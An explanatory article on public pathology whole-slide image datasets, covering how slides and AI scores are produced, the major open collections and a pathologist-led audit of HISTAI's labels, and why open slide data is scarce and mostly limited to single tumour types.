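# Public pathology image datasets: why they are scarce and narrow, and what testing AI on one tumour type can show

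## What is a whole-slide image dataset, and how is AI tested on it?

A whole-slide image (WSI) is a digital scan of an entire glass microscope slide, sharp enough for a pathologist to make a diagnosis from the screen. A whole-slide image dataset is a collection of these scans, each with information attached, most often a diagnosis. Pathologists are doctors who examine tissue to diagnose diseases such as cancer. Researchers train AI models to do parts of that work, such as finding tumour on a slide, naming its type, grading it and counting dividing cells. One of the first uses of deep learning in pathology was an entry to a 2012 contest on recognising dividing cells in breast cancer, according to *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance* (Abels, Pantanowitz and colleagues, 2019).

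Most researchers have no access to a hospital archive, so they test their models on the few public collections. Many of these contain only one tumour type, meaning one diagnostic category such as breast carcinoma or melanoma. Hospital laboratories examine many tumour types and a great deal of tissue with no tumour. The contents of a dataset and the way researchers compute the score partly determine how well a good score on one tumour type predicts performance on others.

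### From tissue to image file

The tissue comes from a biopsy, which removes a small sample for diagnosis, or a resection, an operation to remove diseased tissue. Laboratory staff log the specimen and preserve it in formalin. They inspect large specimens with the naked eye and cut out pieces to examine more closely. They then embed the tissue in paraffin wax and cut it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The sections in the *SurGen* dataset (2025), for example, are 5 micrometres thick. Staff routinely stain the sections with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink.

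A scanner then photographs the section in tiles or strips, and software stitches these together. This takes from several minutes to more than ten per slide, according to *Digital Pathology in Dermatology* (2026). Most laboratories scan at 20× magnification, where a pixel spans about 0.5 micrometres of tissue, or at 40×, where it spans about 0.25. At 40×, one square centimetre of tissue fills 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, or 1.6 billion. At three bytes per pixel, that makes 4.8 gigabytes before compression. *Computational Pathology* (Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same size for such a scan.

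Compressed files are smaller. In *Integrated digital pathology at scale* (2021), Schüffler, Geneslaw and colleagues measured a median file size of 403 megabytes at 20× and 1,105 megabytes at 40× on two scanners from the same maker at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Across the hospital's whole archive, files ranged from 9 megabytes to 40 gigabytes. Much of that variation comes from the amount of tissue on the slide. *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support* (2025) used one scanner at one magnification, and its largest image had 47 times as many pixels as its smallest.

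Every step in preparing and scanning a slide affects the image. Section thickness, dye and fixation all alter the colours, and Hosseini and colleagues note that two scanners can produce different images even when the staining technique is identical.

### Patients, cases, slides and patches

Hospitals number their material in nested levels. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a patient has one record number but may have several cases, one for each time the laboratory registers new material. A case divides into parts (tissue from different locations), a part into wax blocks, and a block into slides. One slide can have several images if staff scan it again. AI developers divide slides further into regions and into patches or tiles, which are small squares typically 224 to 512 pixels on a side. "Case" has a different meaning in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public repository, where each case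 code stands for exactly one patient (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*).

One study can therefore report several valid sample sizes. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product, Paige Prostate, on biopsies from a Brazilian laboratory that had played no role in its development. Several of the authors worked for its maker, Paige. The study included 100 patients, 600 parts and 682 glass slides, and obtained results for 661 images. Counting patches gives much larger numbers. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (2026) reports that the training data for a model named HIPT comprise 10,678 slides, or 408,218 regions, or about 104 million patches.

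There is no fixed ratio between patches, slides and patients. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5,089 patches per slide in one family of public datasets and 14,950 in another. More seriously, patches from the same tumour are not independent. Ten thousand of them show one patient's disease, stained by one laboratory and imaged by one scanner. A model can learn a lot about that tumour from them, but they are a single observation of how tumours differ between people.

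For the same reason, researchers have to split a dataset by patient before they train and test a model. If patches from one patient appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Bussola and colleagues found in *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) that this inflated scores by up to 41 percentage points. The mistake still occurs. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of the test cases in WSI-Bench, a public benchmark, also appear in its training set.

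### Labels and who supplies them

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with a reference they call the ground truth, although in practice this is the result of the best available procedure. Four kinds of ground truth are common.

- A slide diagnosis applies to the whole slide or patient. It usually comes from the report that a pathologist wrote for the patient's care, so it costs little extra, but it does not show where on the slide the tumour lies.
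- An outlined region is a boundary that a pathologist draws on the screen, for example around a tumour.
- A marked cell is a point, box or contour on a single cell or nucleus. Datasets for counting mitotic figures (cells caught in the act of dividing) use these.
- A molecular result, such as a gene mutation, comes from a laboratory assay. It too applies to the whole slide or patient, since nobody can outline a mutation by eye.

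A dataset's labels limit the tasks AI can be tested on. Classification needs only a diagnosis, while detection needs marked objects and segmentation needs outlines. Detailed labels are the hardest to get, because few people besides pathologists can supply them. Hosseini and colleagues describe some ways round this. For one dataset of cell nuclei, non-experts marked the nuclei and a pathologist checked their work. Another team restained slides with an antibody that picks out dividing cells and used the result to label mitotic figures.

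Pathologists also disagree about some images. Some teams discuss a disputed image until they reach a consensus, and others record the disagreement as a measure of difficulty. Others discard the image, which makes the dataset easier than real diagnostic work. In the Brazilian study, da Silva and colleagues accepted a diagnosis as correct when two pathologists' joint reading matched the software's. They cut more sections and ran antibody stains only when the two differed, so an error shared by the pathologists and the software would not have been counted. To check for such errors, the team ran antibody stains on 113 randomly chosen slides from patients on whom everyone had agreed, and found none.

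### From patches to one answer

A whole slide at full resolution is too large for the memory of ordinary hardware, so software separates the tissue from blank glass and cuts it into patches. Each patch passes through an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (1,024 of them in *GCE-MIL* (2026)). A second, much smaller network, the aggregator, then combines thousands of lists into one answer, learning only from a label for the whole slide. This is called multiple instance learning. Early systems used a majority vote, the highest-scoring patch or a plain average. Komura, Ochi and Ishikawa (2024), in *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*, point out that the highest-scoring patch leaves out context, and an average dilutes a small tumour in the normal tissue around it. The standard method now is attention pooling, which learns how much each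 patch should count. The network gives patch *i* a score zᵢ and converts it to a weight αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that all the weights are positive and add up to 1. It multiplies each patch's list hᵢ by its weight, adds the results (h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) and classifies the sum. Developers often display the weights as a heat map of the model's attention, but the model is trained only to get the slide's label right, and *GCE-MIL* warns against treating high weights as good evidence.

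A foundation model here is usually an encoder already trained on a very large number of slides without task labels, for instance by matching altered copies of the same patch. UNI was trained on 100,426 slides and Virchow2 on 3.1 million, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (2026). Developers typically leave the encoder unchanged and train only the aggregator on their own labelled slides, which may number a few hundred. The quality of the results seems to depend mostly on the encoder. When Boutaj and colleagues ranked 19 encoders on patch-level tasks and again on 42 slide-level tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 when the aggregator used simple averaging and 0.81 when it used attention pooling. Several foundation models were trained on TCGA, which complicates testing because a "new" test slide from TCGA may have been in the encoder's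 training data.

### Test sets and scores

The training set is the part of the data the model learns from. An internal test set comes from the same collection, but developers hold it back until the end. External validation means testing on data from a different source, normally another hospital. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026), for example, also includes testing on patients from a different time period.

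The Brazilian study, an external validation, can serve to define the usual scores. The software gave a verdict on 579 parts, and the published figures yield these counts:

| | Truly cancer or suspicious | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 173 (true positives) | 27 (false positives) | 200 |
| Software calls it benign | 2 (false negatives) | 377 (true negatives) | 379 |
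| Total | 175 | 404 | 579 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives among everything that should raise a flag: 173/175, or 0.99. Recall is another name for it.
- Specificity is the share of benign parts that the software calls benign: 377/404, or 0.93.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 173/200, or 0.865. Precision is another name for it. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it falls when disease is rarer, even if the model behaves exactly as before.
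- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.92.

F1 is the natural score for finding cells because it leaves out true negatives, and there is no sensible way to count every place on a slide where a model correctly found no mitotic figure.

All of these depend on a threshold, because the model gives each image a score and someone decides how high that score must be to flag the image. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Paige Prostate reached an AUC of 0.996 per slide.

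Software with a high AUC can still fail in use. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.3. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a cancer that scored 0.7 now scores 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5, and the software misses it. In *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) prefer sensitivity and specificity partly for this reason. They describe products whose makers reset the threshold at each new laboratory, using about 30 local slides or cases.

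Specificity also depends on the unit of counting. The Brazilian specificity was 0.93 per part but 0.78 per patient (39 of the 50 patients without cancer), because one false alarm among a patient's six or so parts is enough to flag the patient. If false alarms had occurred at random among benign parts, the per-patient figure would have been about 0.66 (the unrounded per-part specificity to the sixth power). Some must therefore have occurred in the same patients, or in patients who had cancer elsewhere in the prostate.

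### What a test can support

People use scores like these to support claims that range from narrow to broad. The narrowest is that the model works on this dataset. An internal test can establish that if no patient has slides in both the training and test sets. The result applies to slides from the same laboratories, chosen and labelled in the same way.

Showing that a model works on the same tumour type at other hospitals takes external validation. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026) tested a detector for a common skin cancer at two outside hospitals. Accuracy was 90.0% in Helsinki, with an AUC of 0.95, and 92.0% at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, with an AUC of 0.92. Helsinki had the higher AUC but the lower accuracy, which can happen when a threshold suits one hospital better than another. These results are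 decent evidence that the model works at other hospitals, but only for basal cell carcinoma.

The broadest claim is that the model works on whatever a laboratory receives. To support it, the test cases need to match the laboratory's case mix, the proportions in which different diagnoses and kinds of specimen arrive. Public benchmarks rarely come close to matching it. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy diagnosis* (2026) observes that developers usually train on typical examples that pathologists agree about, and that the resulting scores offer limited insight into real practice. da Silva and colleagues avoided selecting easy cases by taking 100 consecutive patients, but every specimen was a prostate needle biopsy. Of the 27 false alarms, 14 were atrophy, a harmless shrinking of the glands, and most of the others were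 normal prostate tissue. A stomach or skin biopsy would contain different lookalikes, which this study did not test.

*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends evaluating each tool for its specific intended use. That narrower approach matches the US market, where Matzko and colleagues could find only four FDA-authorised AI products for whole-slide cancer images, all for a narrow range of applications.

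## Which public slide collections exist, and how many tumour types do they cover?

The main open collections contain about 180,000 whole-slide images that researchers can download. More than 60% of them are in HISTAI, a dataset that the company HistAI released in 2025. Most of the other collections cover a single organ or tumour type. The table also includes Bigpicture, a European project that grants access only on application.

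| Collection | Year | Slides | Patients | Tumour types | Source | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | from 2006 | about 30,000 | about 11,000 | 32 | many hospitals, mostly US | diagnosis, molecular results, survival | free download |
| CPTAC | ongoing | 2,059 (2024 count) | 134 in the breast part | 14 | many hospitals | diagnosis, protein and gene data | free download |
| GTEx | 2024 (slide release) | 25,503 | at least 894 | none (normal tissue) | US donors | tissue, gene activity | free download |
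| CAMELYON16 | 2016 | 399 | 399 | 1 (breast cancer in lymph nodes) | 2 Dutch centres | tumour present or absent, outlines | free download |
| CAMELYON17 | 2017 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 (as above) | 5 Dutch centres | stage for 100 patients, outlines on 50 slides | free download |
| PANDA | 2020 | 10,616 | – | 1 (prostate cancer) | 2 centres, Dutch and Swedish | Gleason grade | free download |
| BRACS | 2020 | 547 | 189 | breast only, 7 classes from normal to invasive | 1 Italian institute | diagnosis, 4,539 labelled regions | free download |
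| SurGen | 2025 | 1,020 | 843 | 1 (colorectal cancer) | UK | gene mutations, survival | free download |
| HISTAI | 2025 | over 112,000 | 44,564 cases | many | undisclosed | text from pathology records | free after registration |
| Bigpicture | ongoing | 65,407 (July 2025) | – | many | European hospitals, drug companies | varies | by application |

The Gleason grade rates how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. The Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) is a US programme that studies the proteins in tumours. The Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx) studies gene activity in normal tissue, so it can supply only tumour-free slides. Its slides take up 8.5 terabytes, according to *New additions to the IDC public collection of DICOM slide microscopy images* (Fedorov, 2024).

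Published sizes for the same collection often differ. For PANDA, Komura and colleagues give 12,625 slides, while *HISTAI* (Nechaev, Pchelnikov and Ivanova, 2025), which introduced the dataset of the same name, gives 10,616. The smaller number counts only the public slides, because the contest's organisers kept the rest for scoring. For TCGA, Komura and colleagues give more than 18,000 slides, while *HISTAI* gives about 33,500. A figure near 30,000 seems most reliable, since ISB-CGC's *TCGA Radiology and Pathology Image Data Set* lists just over 30,000 files in an open storage area.

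The slides are usually easy to get. *Towards progressive whole-slide image analysis with multi-scale pyramidal network* (2026) used TCGA, CAMELYON16, PANDA and SurGen, which are all on public websites. Its liver dataset, SteatoSITE, required an approved application. The US National Cancer Institute's Imaging Data Commons also gathers many collections, including TCGA, CPTAC and GTEx, in one archive. More than 95% of the archive's data carry a licence that allows commercial use, according to the institute's *Imaging Data Commons* page.

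### TCGA is 32 collections in one

TCGA began as a genetics project, and its organisers chose cancers with a poor prognosis and enough available samples, according to Seven Bridges' *The Cancer Genome Atlas*. That source lists 33 cancer types, but the slides cover 32. The missing type is probably acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that forms no solid tumour to cut into sections.

TCGA stores each cancer type as a separate cohort with its own code, such as TCGA-BRCA for breast cancer or TCGA-LUAD for lung adenocarcinoma. Many researchers download only one cohort, so results reported "on TCGA" may cover a single tumour type. Most of the tissue comes from operations to remove a cancer, because the genetic tests needed sizeable pieces of tumour. Small diagnostic biopsies and benign lesions are rare.

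The cohorts also differ in size. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence* (Kalra, Tizhoosh and colleagues, 2020) lists 1,116 permanent slides of breast cancer, 43 of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma and 39 of cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. Permanent slides are made from tissue in paraffin wax, the standard method. Kalra and colleagues built a search engine that finds the slides most similar to a given slide, and they chose the diagnosis by a vote among the five closest matches. Within the group of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, this diagnosis was right for 94% of the 378 slides of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, but for only 44% of the cholangiocarcinoma slides. Part of that gap may come from the method, since a slide of a rare type has few others of its type to match. When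 the engine searched all organs at once, its accuracy on permanent slides had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of patients in each tumour group.

About 56% of TCGA's slides are frozen sections. To make one, staff freeze fresh tissue and cut it straight away, instead of fixing it and embedding it in wax as they do for permanent slides. Surgeons rely on this quick method when they need an answer during an operation, but ice crystals distort the cells. Kalra and colleagues' counts for each tumour group add up to 14,887 frozen and 11,561 permanent slides. Nechaev and colleagues describe all of TCGA's slides as diagnostic, which these counts contradict. Pathologists make most final diagnoses on permanent slides, so a model's developers need to state which kind they used.

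### Seventeen breast datasets

Breast cancer has an unusually large number of public datasets. Tafavvoghi, Bongo and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Available Datasets of Breast Histopathology H&E Whole-Slide Images*, searched nine literature databases and nine data repositories for them. They found 17, with a total of 10,385 H&E slides. They excluded another 32 datasets that offered only patches and 57 that were private or required a data agreement.

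The total overstates how much breast tumour is available. GTEx contributes 894 slides of normal breast, while CAMELYON16, CAMELYON17 and the smaller SLN-Breast contain lymph node slides. These four sets hold 2,423 slides, 23% of the total. TCGA's breast cohort is the largest of the 17, with 3,111 slides from 1,098 patients, but Kalra and colleagues' count suggests that only a little over a third of those are permanent slides.

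Some datasets also reuse each other's slides. All 821 slides in TUPAC16, a contest on how fast breast tumours grow, come from TCGA, so the review did not count it among the 17. It did count DRYAD, which contains 195 TCGA slides, and TIGER, which contains 151. TIGER's TCGA slides are among 195 on which pathologists outlined different kinds of tissue. If a team trained a model on TCGA and then tested it on those 195 slides as "external" data, 77% of them could already have been in its training data. Reuse has benefits too, since the TUPAC16 organisers added growth scores that TCGA lacks.

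Documentation is patchy. Only six of the 17 datasets come with clinical data about the patients, and the review lists no scanner for five of them, including TCGA's breast cohort. Resolution varies as well:

- ACROBAT, a Swedish dataset, has pixels 0.91 micrometres wide, although the original scans had pixels of 0.23. Its creators shrank the images to save space.
- CPTAC's breast slides come at both 0.25 and 0.50 micrometres per pixel. A patch of the same pixel dimensions covers four times as much tissue at the coarser setting, so developers who overlook the difference will mix two magnifications.
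- DRYAD's images have an unknown pixel size and are too coarse for finding individual cells.

Tafavvoghi and colleagues also examined 176 papers that used or reviewed these datasets. TCGA's breast cohort appeared in 52% of them. Only 28% used more than one dataset, and 14% used an external validation set. None used BCNB, the only one of the 17 datasets from Asia. It has 1,058 slides from 1,058 patients in China. BCNB was released in 2022, a year before the search, so researchers had little time to adopt it.

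### Counts by organ

The broadest inventory is *Project Imaging-X*, in which Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets. They found 117 in histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. These are the groups they describe:

| Organ or tissue | Datasets | "Images" |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 25 | about 53,000 |
| Several organs | 17 | about 1,180,000 |
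| Colon and rectum | 12 | about 113,000 |
| Prostate | 9 | about 42,000 |
| Lymph nodes | 9 | about 537,000 |
| Lung | 7 | about 38,000 |
| Blood | 5 | about 53,000 |

The dataset counts are more useful than the image counts because an "image" can be a whole slide or a single patch. The 117 datasets contain roughly 2.22 million images, of which about 2.15 million are patches and only about 67,000 are slides. Colorectal cancer seems to have nearly three times as many images as prostate cancer, but 100,000 of them are patches from one dataset, CRC100K, while PANDA's 10,616 prostate images are whole slides.

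The survey lists 328,000 lymph node images in PatchCamelyon and 220,000 in Histopathologic Cancer Detection, but neither dataset adds patients to those in CAMELYON16. Both consist of patches from CAMELYON16, which has 399 slides, and the second is the first with duplicates removed.

The slide total has a different problem. At 67,000, it is smaller than HISTAI alone, so it is well below what is now available.

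An organ is also a broader category than a tumour type, so a breast dataset may contain several diagnoses, as BRACS does. A dataset with several organs may contain few slides of each. Quilt-1M, which pairs pictures from YouTube videos and other sources with text, accounts for one million of the 1.18 million images in the multi-organ group. It is useful for teaching a model to describe tissue, but it has no whole slides. Some datasets do have the same careful labels for several tumour types, such as MIDOG++, which marks dividing cells in seven.

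### HISTAI and its audit

HISTAI is the largest attempt so far to build a broad public collection. The first release, in May 2025, had 60,110 slides from 26,142 cases, and 86% of the slides showed skin. HistAI then added a Mixed directory, with 52,691 slides from 21,137 cases, which brought the total to over 112,000 slides. About 92,500 have the standard H&E stain, and most of the rest have antibody stains. Each case comes with text from its pathology record, such as a description of the tissue and a conclusion.

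In April 2026, Hewitt, Reitsam and colleagues published *HISTAI*, a pathologist-led audit of the dataset. They analysed the records of the whole collection, then examined 328 cases more closely and compared the images with the recorded diagnosis in 198 of them.

The HistAI collection is smaller than advertised. HistAI reports 47,279 cases, but the file of records had 46,128 entries, of which 1,549 were exact duplicates. Hewitt and colleagues put the number of unique cases at 44,564, which is 15 fewer than subtracting the duplicates gives, and they do not explain the difference. Age and sex were available for only 55% of cases.

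HISTAI's mix of cases was unusual for a public dataset, though uneven across specialties. Skin made up 47.1% of cases and the digestive system 24.0%, and no other specialty reached 10%. Users could not easily see this from the records, because the specialty field was filled in for only 39.6% of cases. The auditors inferred most of the others from specimen descriptions. About 55.0% of cases were benign and 25.9% malignant. Another 1,776 cases, or 4%, had wording such as "suspicious" or "cannot be excluded". The large benign share could make HISTAI valuable for testing how often AI raises false alarms, which collections of cancers cannot do well.

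The labels can mislead anyone unfamiliar with hospital records, because the final diagnosis is in a column called "Conclusion", while the column called "Diagnosis" often has something vaguer or different. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that "Diagnosis" is what the referring doctor thought before the pathologist examined the tissue. In one type of mismatch, the "Diagnosis" column has only "Lung Cancer", while the "Conclusion" column has a specific rare tumour. The two columns agreed fully in 20.7% of the 328 cases and conflicted in 27.1%. HistAI explains on the download site, but not in the paper, which column to use.

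Even the correct column was often unusable. Of the 198 cases whose images the auditors reviewed, 60 (30.3%) lacked a clear and correct diagnosis:

| Problem in the "Conclusion" column | Cases | Share of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular test result instead of a diagnosis | 20 | 10.1% |
| Several diagnoses, with no way to match them to the image | 18 | 9.1% |
| Further analysis needed before a diagnosis | 14 | 7.1% |
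| Diagnosis contradicts the image | 8 | 4.0% |

Of the 60 cases that make up the 30.3%, 52 had a missing or unclear diagnosis and eight had a wrong one. A careful user could spot the 52 from the text and leave them out. The eight wrong diagnoses are harder to catch, because someone has to look at the slide. If a user removed only the 52 unclear cases, 146 would remain, and eight of those (5.5%) would have the wrong label. A model that diagnosed every slide correctly would then appear to be only 94.5% accurate.

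Neither percentage necessarily applies to all of HISTAI. The auditors drew 98 of the 198 cases at random from the whole collection. They took the other 100 from the chest directory and the larger colorectal directory, 50 from each, although these two directories contain only about 4% of the collection. Hewitt and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 24.2% to 36.9% for the 30.3%, which reflects the small sample but not this imbalance. If skin records are tidier than the others, the true rate could be lower.

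Some diagnoses were also out of date. The World Health Organization now requires genetic information to classify adult diffuse gliomas, a group of brain tumours. The auditors found 55 cases, and none met the current criteria. Only 15 included the status of IDH, a gene that has been essential to the diagnosis since 2016. These cases could not be used to train or test a model on modern glioma diagnosis.

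HistAI has not disclosed where the slides came from, how it chose the cases, how it removed patients' identities or whether an ethics committee approved the release. The missing origins are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because researchers cannot set one hospital aside for testing without knowing which hospital each case came from. Nechaev and colleagues also cannot say which scanner model produced a given slide. They disclose that the company trained its Hibou foundation models on a larger dataset that includes HISTAI, so HISTAI is not a fair test for models built on Hibou.

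Hewitt and colleagues still call HISTAI a valuable resource and commend its creators for releasing it. HistAI updated the file of records in May 2026, a month after the audit appeared, so the audit's figures describe an earlier version. The company also sells slides, and HistAI (2026) reports that its commercial collection passed 300,000 that same month, nearly three times the size of the open one.

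### Newer and less open collections

Bigpicture may eventually be larger than any of these. Its co-leader, Katrien Grünberg, told Bristow (2026, *AI Training*) that it aims to collect three million slides. Two million would be non-clinical slides from drug companies, and one million would come from hospitals and other clinical partners. The project deliberately collects everyday material, such as normal lymph nodes, as well as rare cases. It also has specialist groups for areas such as liver, skin and lung, partly so that a common disease like breast cancer doesn't dominate.

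The repository is a long way from its target of three million slides. CORDIS's *Central Repository for Digital Pathology*, the project's official progress report, gives a total of 65,407 by July 2025. Show notes for an undated episode of the Digital Pathology Podcast give 115,000, which is still under 4% of the target. Researchers have to describe their planned use, and a committee, or in some cases the hospital that supplied the slides, decides whether to grant them a licence.

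Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia has about 100,000 images that researchers can download after registering. A subset of 3,505 breast images has annotations, according to Temple University's *TUH Digital Pathology Data and Resources*.

The Imaging Data Commons is also growing, mostly through single-disease collections. Its 2026 additions include slides of Burkitt lymphoma, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, cervical cancer and lung cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's *CRDC Components* (2026). Researchers can combine these collections to test a model on more cancers, but each collection comes from different hospitals and scanners. A model might therefore distinguish the cancers partly by how each laboratory prepared its slides.

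*DALPHIN* is a benchmark for AI assistants that answer questions about pathology images. Its 300 cases come from six institutions in six countries and cover 130 diagnoses, including rare cancers and conditions that are not tumours. That is far more variety per case than in any collection in the first table, but it leaves an average of only 2.3 cases per diagnosis. DALPHIN can therefore show whether an assistant handles varied cases overall, but not how well it recognises any particular disease. The whole-slide images are also low-resolution, with sharper pictures only of selected regions.

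### Size, breadth and label quality

No open collection is large, broad and carefully labelled at once. CAMELYON16 has tumour outlines, but only 399 slides and one tumour type. CAMELYON17 has more slides, but outlines on only 50. PANDA has over 10,000 slides, each with a grade, but covers only one cancer. TCGA has a similar number of permanent slides across 32 cancers, an average of about 360 each, but most of its labels apply to the whole slide or patient.

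Narrow datasets can have poor labels too. Hopson and Mildon (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS* that new annotations of PANDA slides gave consistently lower grades than the original ones, especially where the original grade was high. They take this as a sign of possible errors in PANDA. Grading is partly subjective, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between pathologists.

For a test across many tumour types, the practical choice today is between TCGA and HISTAI. TCGA's cases are better documented, but few are benign. Most HISTAI cases are benign, but pathologists would need to check the labels first. At the audit's rates, a team that drew 1,000 HISTAI cases would find about 260 without a clear diagnosis and would have to review the remaining 740 or so slides to find about 40 wrong labels. A hospital pathology department could manage that work, and the resulting test set would be broader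 than any single-tumour-type dataset. It would still be mostly skin and digestive tissue, from hospitals known only to HistAI.

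## Why are open slide collections scarce, and why do so many hold one tumour type?

Hospitals have far more slides than researchers can download. The main open collections together hold roughly 180,000. The Medical University of Graz in Austria handled more than twice that number in 2023 alone (397,942), according to *From slides to AI-ready maps* (Fiala, Plass and colleagues, 2025). Tuscany's public laboratories process about 2.39 million slides a year, or about 180,000 every four weeks, according to *Toward a regional digital pathology network in Tuscany*.

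The shortage therefore arises after diagnosis. Many laboratories never scan their slides, and publishing scans brings costs, legal duties and privacy risks.

### Scanning and storage

In a 2025 survey of 378 leaders of US pathology practices, 26% said their practice digitised slides and 15% used the scans for primary diagnosis, according to the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026). The rate was higher in academic hospitals than elsewhere. The research firm KLAS gave The Pathologist a lower estimate in 2026, saying that fewer than 15% of US healthcare organisations had started to adopt digital pathology.

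A laboratory can have a scanner and still lack a digital archive. In a Jordanian survey, about 70% of participants reported having a scanner, but only 10% used digital pathology in routine diagnosis (*Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*). In a South African survey, 3% of pathologists used digital pathology daily for routine work (*Digital Pathology in South Africa*).

Some countries are much further ahead in digitising pathology. Dark Daily reports that a 2024 planning document from the Welsh health service described Scotland and Northern Ireland as almost fully digitised. But widespread scanning does not by itself produce open data, since SurGen, the only UK collection among the main open ones, has only 1,020 slides.

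Scans are also expensive to keep. *Department Wide Validation in Digital Pathology* describes a teaching hospital in south-east England that produces more than 1,500 scans and 1.6 terabytes of data a day. At that rate, the roughly 372,000 slides it produces each year would fill about 400 terabytes. *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice* describes a Portuguese laboratory that keeps every scan and has 600 terabytes of raw storage. That would hold about a year and a half of the English hospital's slides. Sending 400 terabytes over the Portuguese laboratory's one-gigabit connection would take at least 37 days.

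The cheapest policy is to keep scans only until the pathologist has made the diagnosis, since storing the glass slides already satisfies regulators (*Digital Pathology in Hematopathology*). A laboratory that does this has no archive of scans to share, even though it uses them for diagnosis.

Old scans may not suit new research either. University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands began building a digital archive in 2007, when it had about 167,000 slides a year to scan. The early scans had pixels 0.50 micrometres wide, and nobody checked image quality, according to *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*. Recent datasets for counting dividing cells use pixels at most half that width, so a team that wanted such images from the early archive would have to rescan the slides.

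Someone also has to find the right slides. A case at Graz has about seven slides on average, and the records often don't show which contain tumour, inflammation or only fat. Fiala and colleagues report that the archive therefore supplies whole cases, and that people still identify what is on each slide mainly by looking through a microscope.

### Ethics approval

Before a team publishes patients' slides, it usually needs approval from an ethics committee. Animal slides can be much easier to publish, as the MIDOG contests on detecting mitotic figures show. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023) introduced MIDOG++, which covers 503 tumours of three human and four canine types. UMC Utrecht's ethics board approved using the human tumours and publishing the anonymised images. The dog tumours came from veterinary laboratories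 in Vienna, Berlin and New York, and their use needed no approval.

Dogs account for 249 of the 503 cases and 71% of the labelled mitotic figures (8,427 of 11,937). Nearly half of the mitotic figures in dogs come from lymphosarcoma, a fast-growing cancer of white blood cells.

*Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mix in the 2025 contest's test set, where five of the 12 tumour types come from dogs or cats. Ethics boards in Utrecht, Szeged and Erlangen-Nürnberg approved the use of human slides, while the archived animal samples again needed no approval. Animal tumours can fill a gap, as in MIDOG++, where the only lung tumours are canine. The University of Szeged in Hungary, a new partner with its own ethics approval, provided the human lung cancer in the 2025 test set.

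MIDOG++ includes animal tumours partly because the paperwork is easier and partly because all three pathologists who labelled it work at veterinary institutions, so they had ready access to such cases and experience in reading them.

The Utrecht approval has the same reference number in both publications, which suggests that a hospital can reuse one approval for several datasets. Adding slides from a hospital that has already agreed may therefore take much less work than adding a new hospital, which would favour datasets with few sources.

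Even after approval, patients may have the right to leave a study at any time, and a hospital might then have to remove their data from every database and every model trained on it. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2023) describes removing one patient's influence from a trained model as an open problem. A hospital also has no practical way to recall copies that other people have downloaded. The paper suggests that public concern about privacy may be the biggest cause of the shortage of open data, but it does not compare this with the other causes.

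### Can a slide identify a patient?

A slide file can contain patient identifiers in its filename, a photograph of the slide's label, pen marks on the glass or hidden fields, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Patient details on a badly placed label can also extend into the scanned tissue area (*High‐throughput whole‐slide scanning to enable large‐scale data repository building*).

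Some cleaning methods remove only the link to the label photograph, so viewing software no longer shows the picture but it remains in the file. *Anonymization of Whole Slide Images in Histopathology for Research and Education* (2022) also warns that the scan date and the scanner's serial number can help identify a patient even after the case number is deleted. An attacker would normally need access to the hospital's records to use these details.

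Hospitals can remove these identifiers, but the slides still show the patient's tissue. Several teams have tested whether software can recognise a patient from that tissue, in each case by matching one slide to others.

Holub, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy risks of whole-slide image sharing in digital pathology*, assumed an attacker who already has slides from known patients and obtains anonymous slides from the same people. The attacker runs every slide through an encoder and uses software to look for the closest match. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, trained a model to assign slides to patients, using two public lung cancer datasets and a private collection of meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. Zhang and colleagues ran two existing foundation models on TCGA slides and trained only a simple classifier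 on the output.

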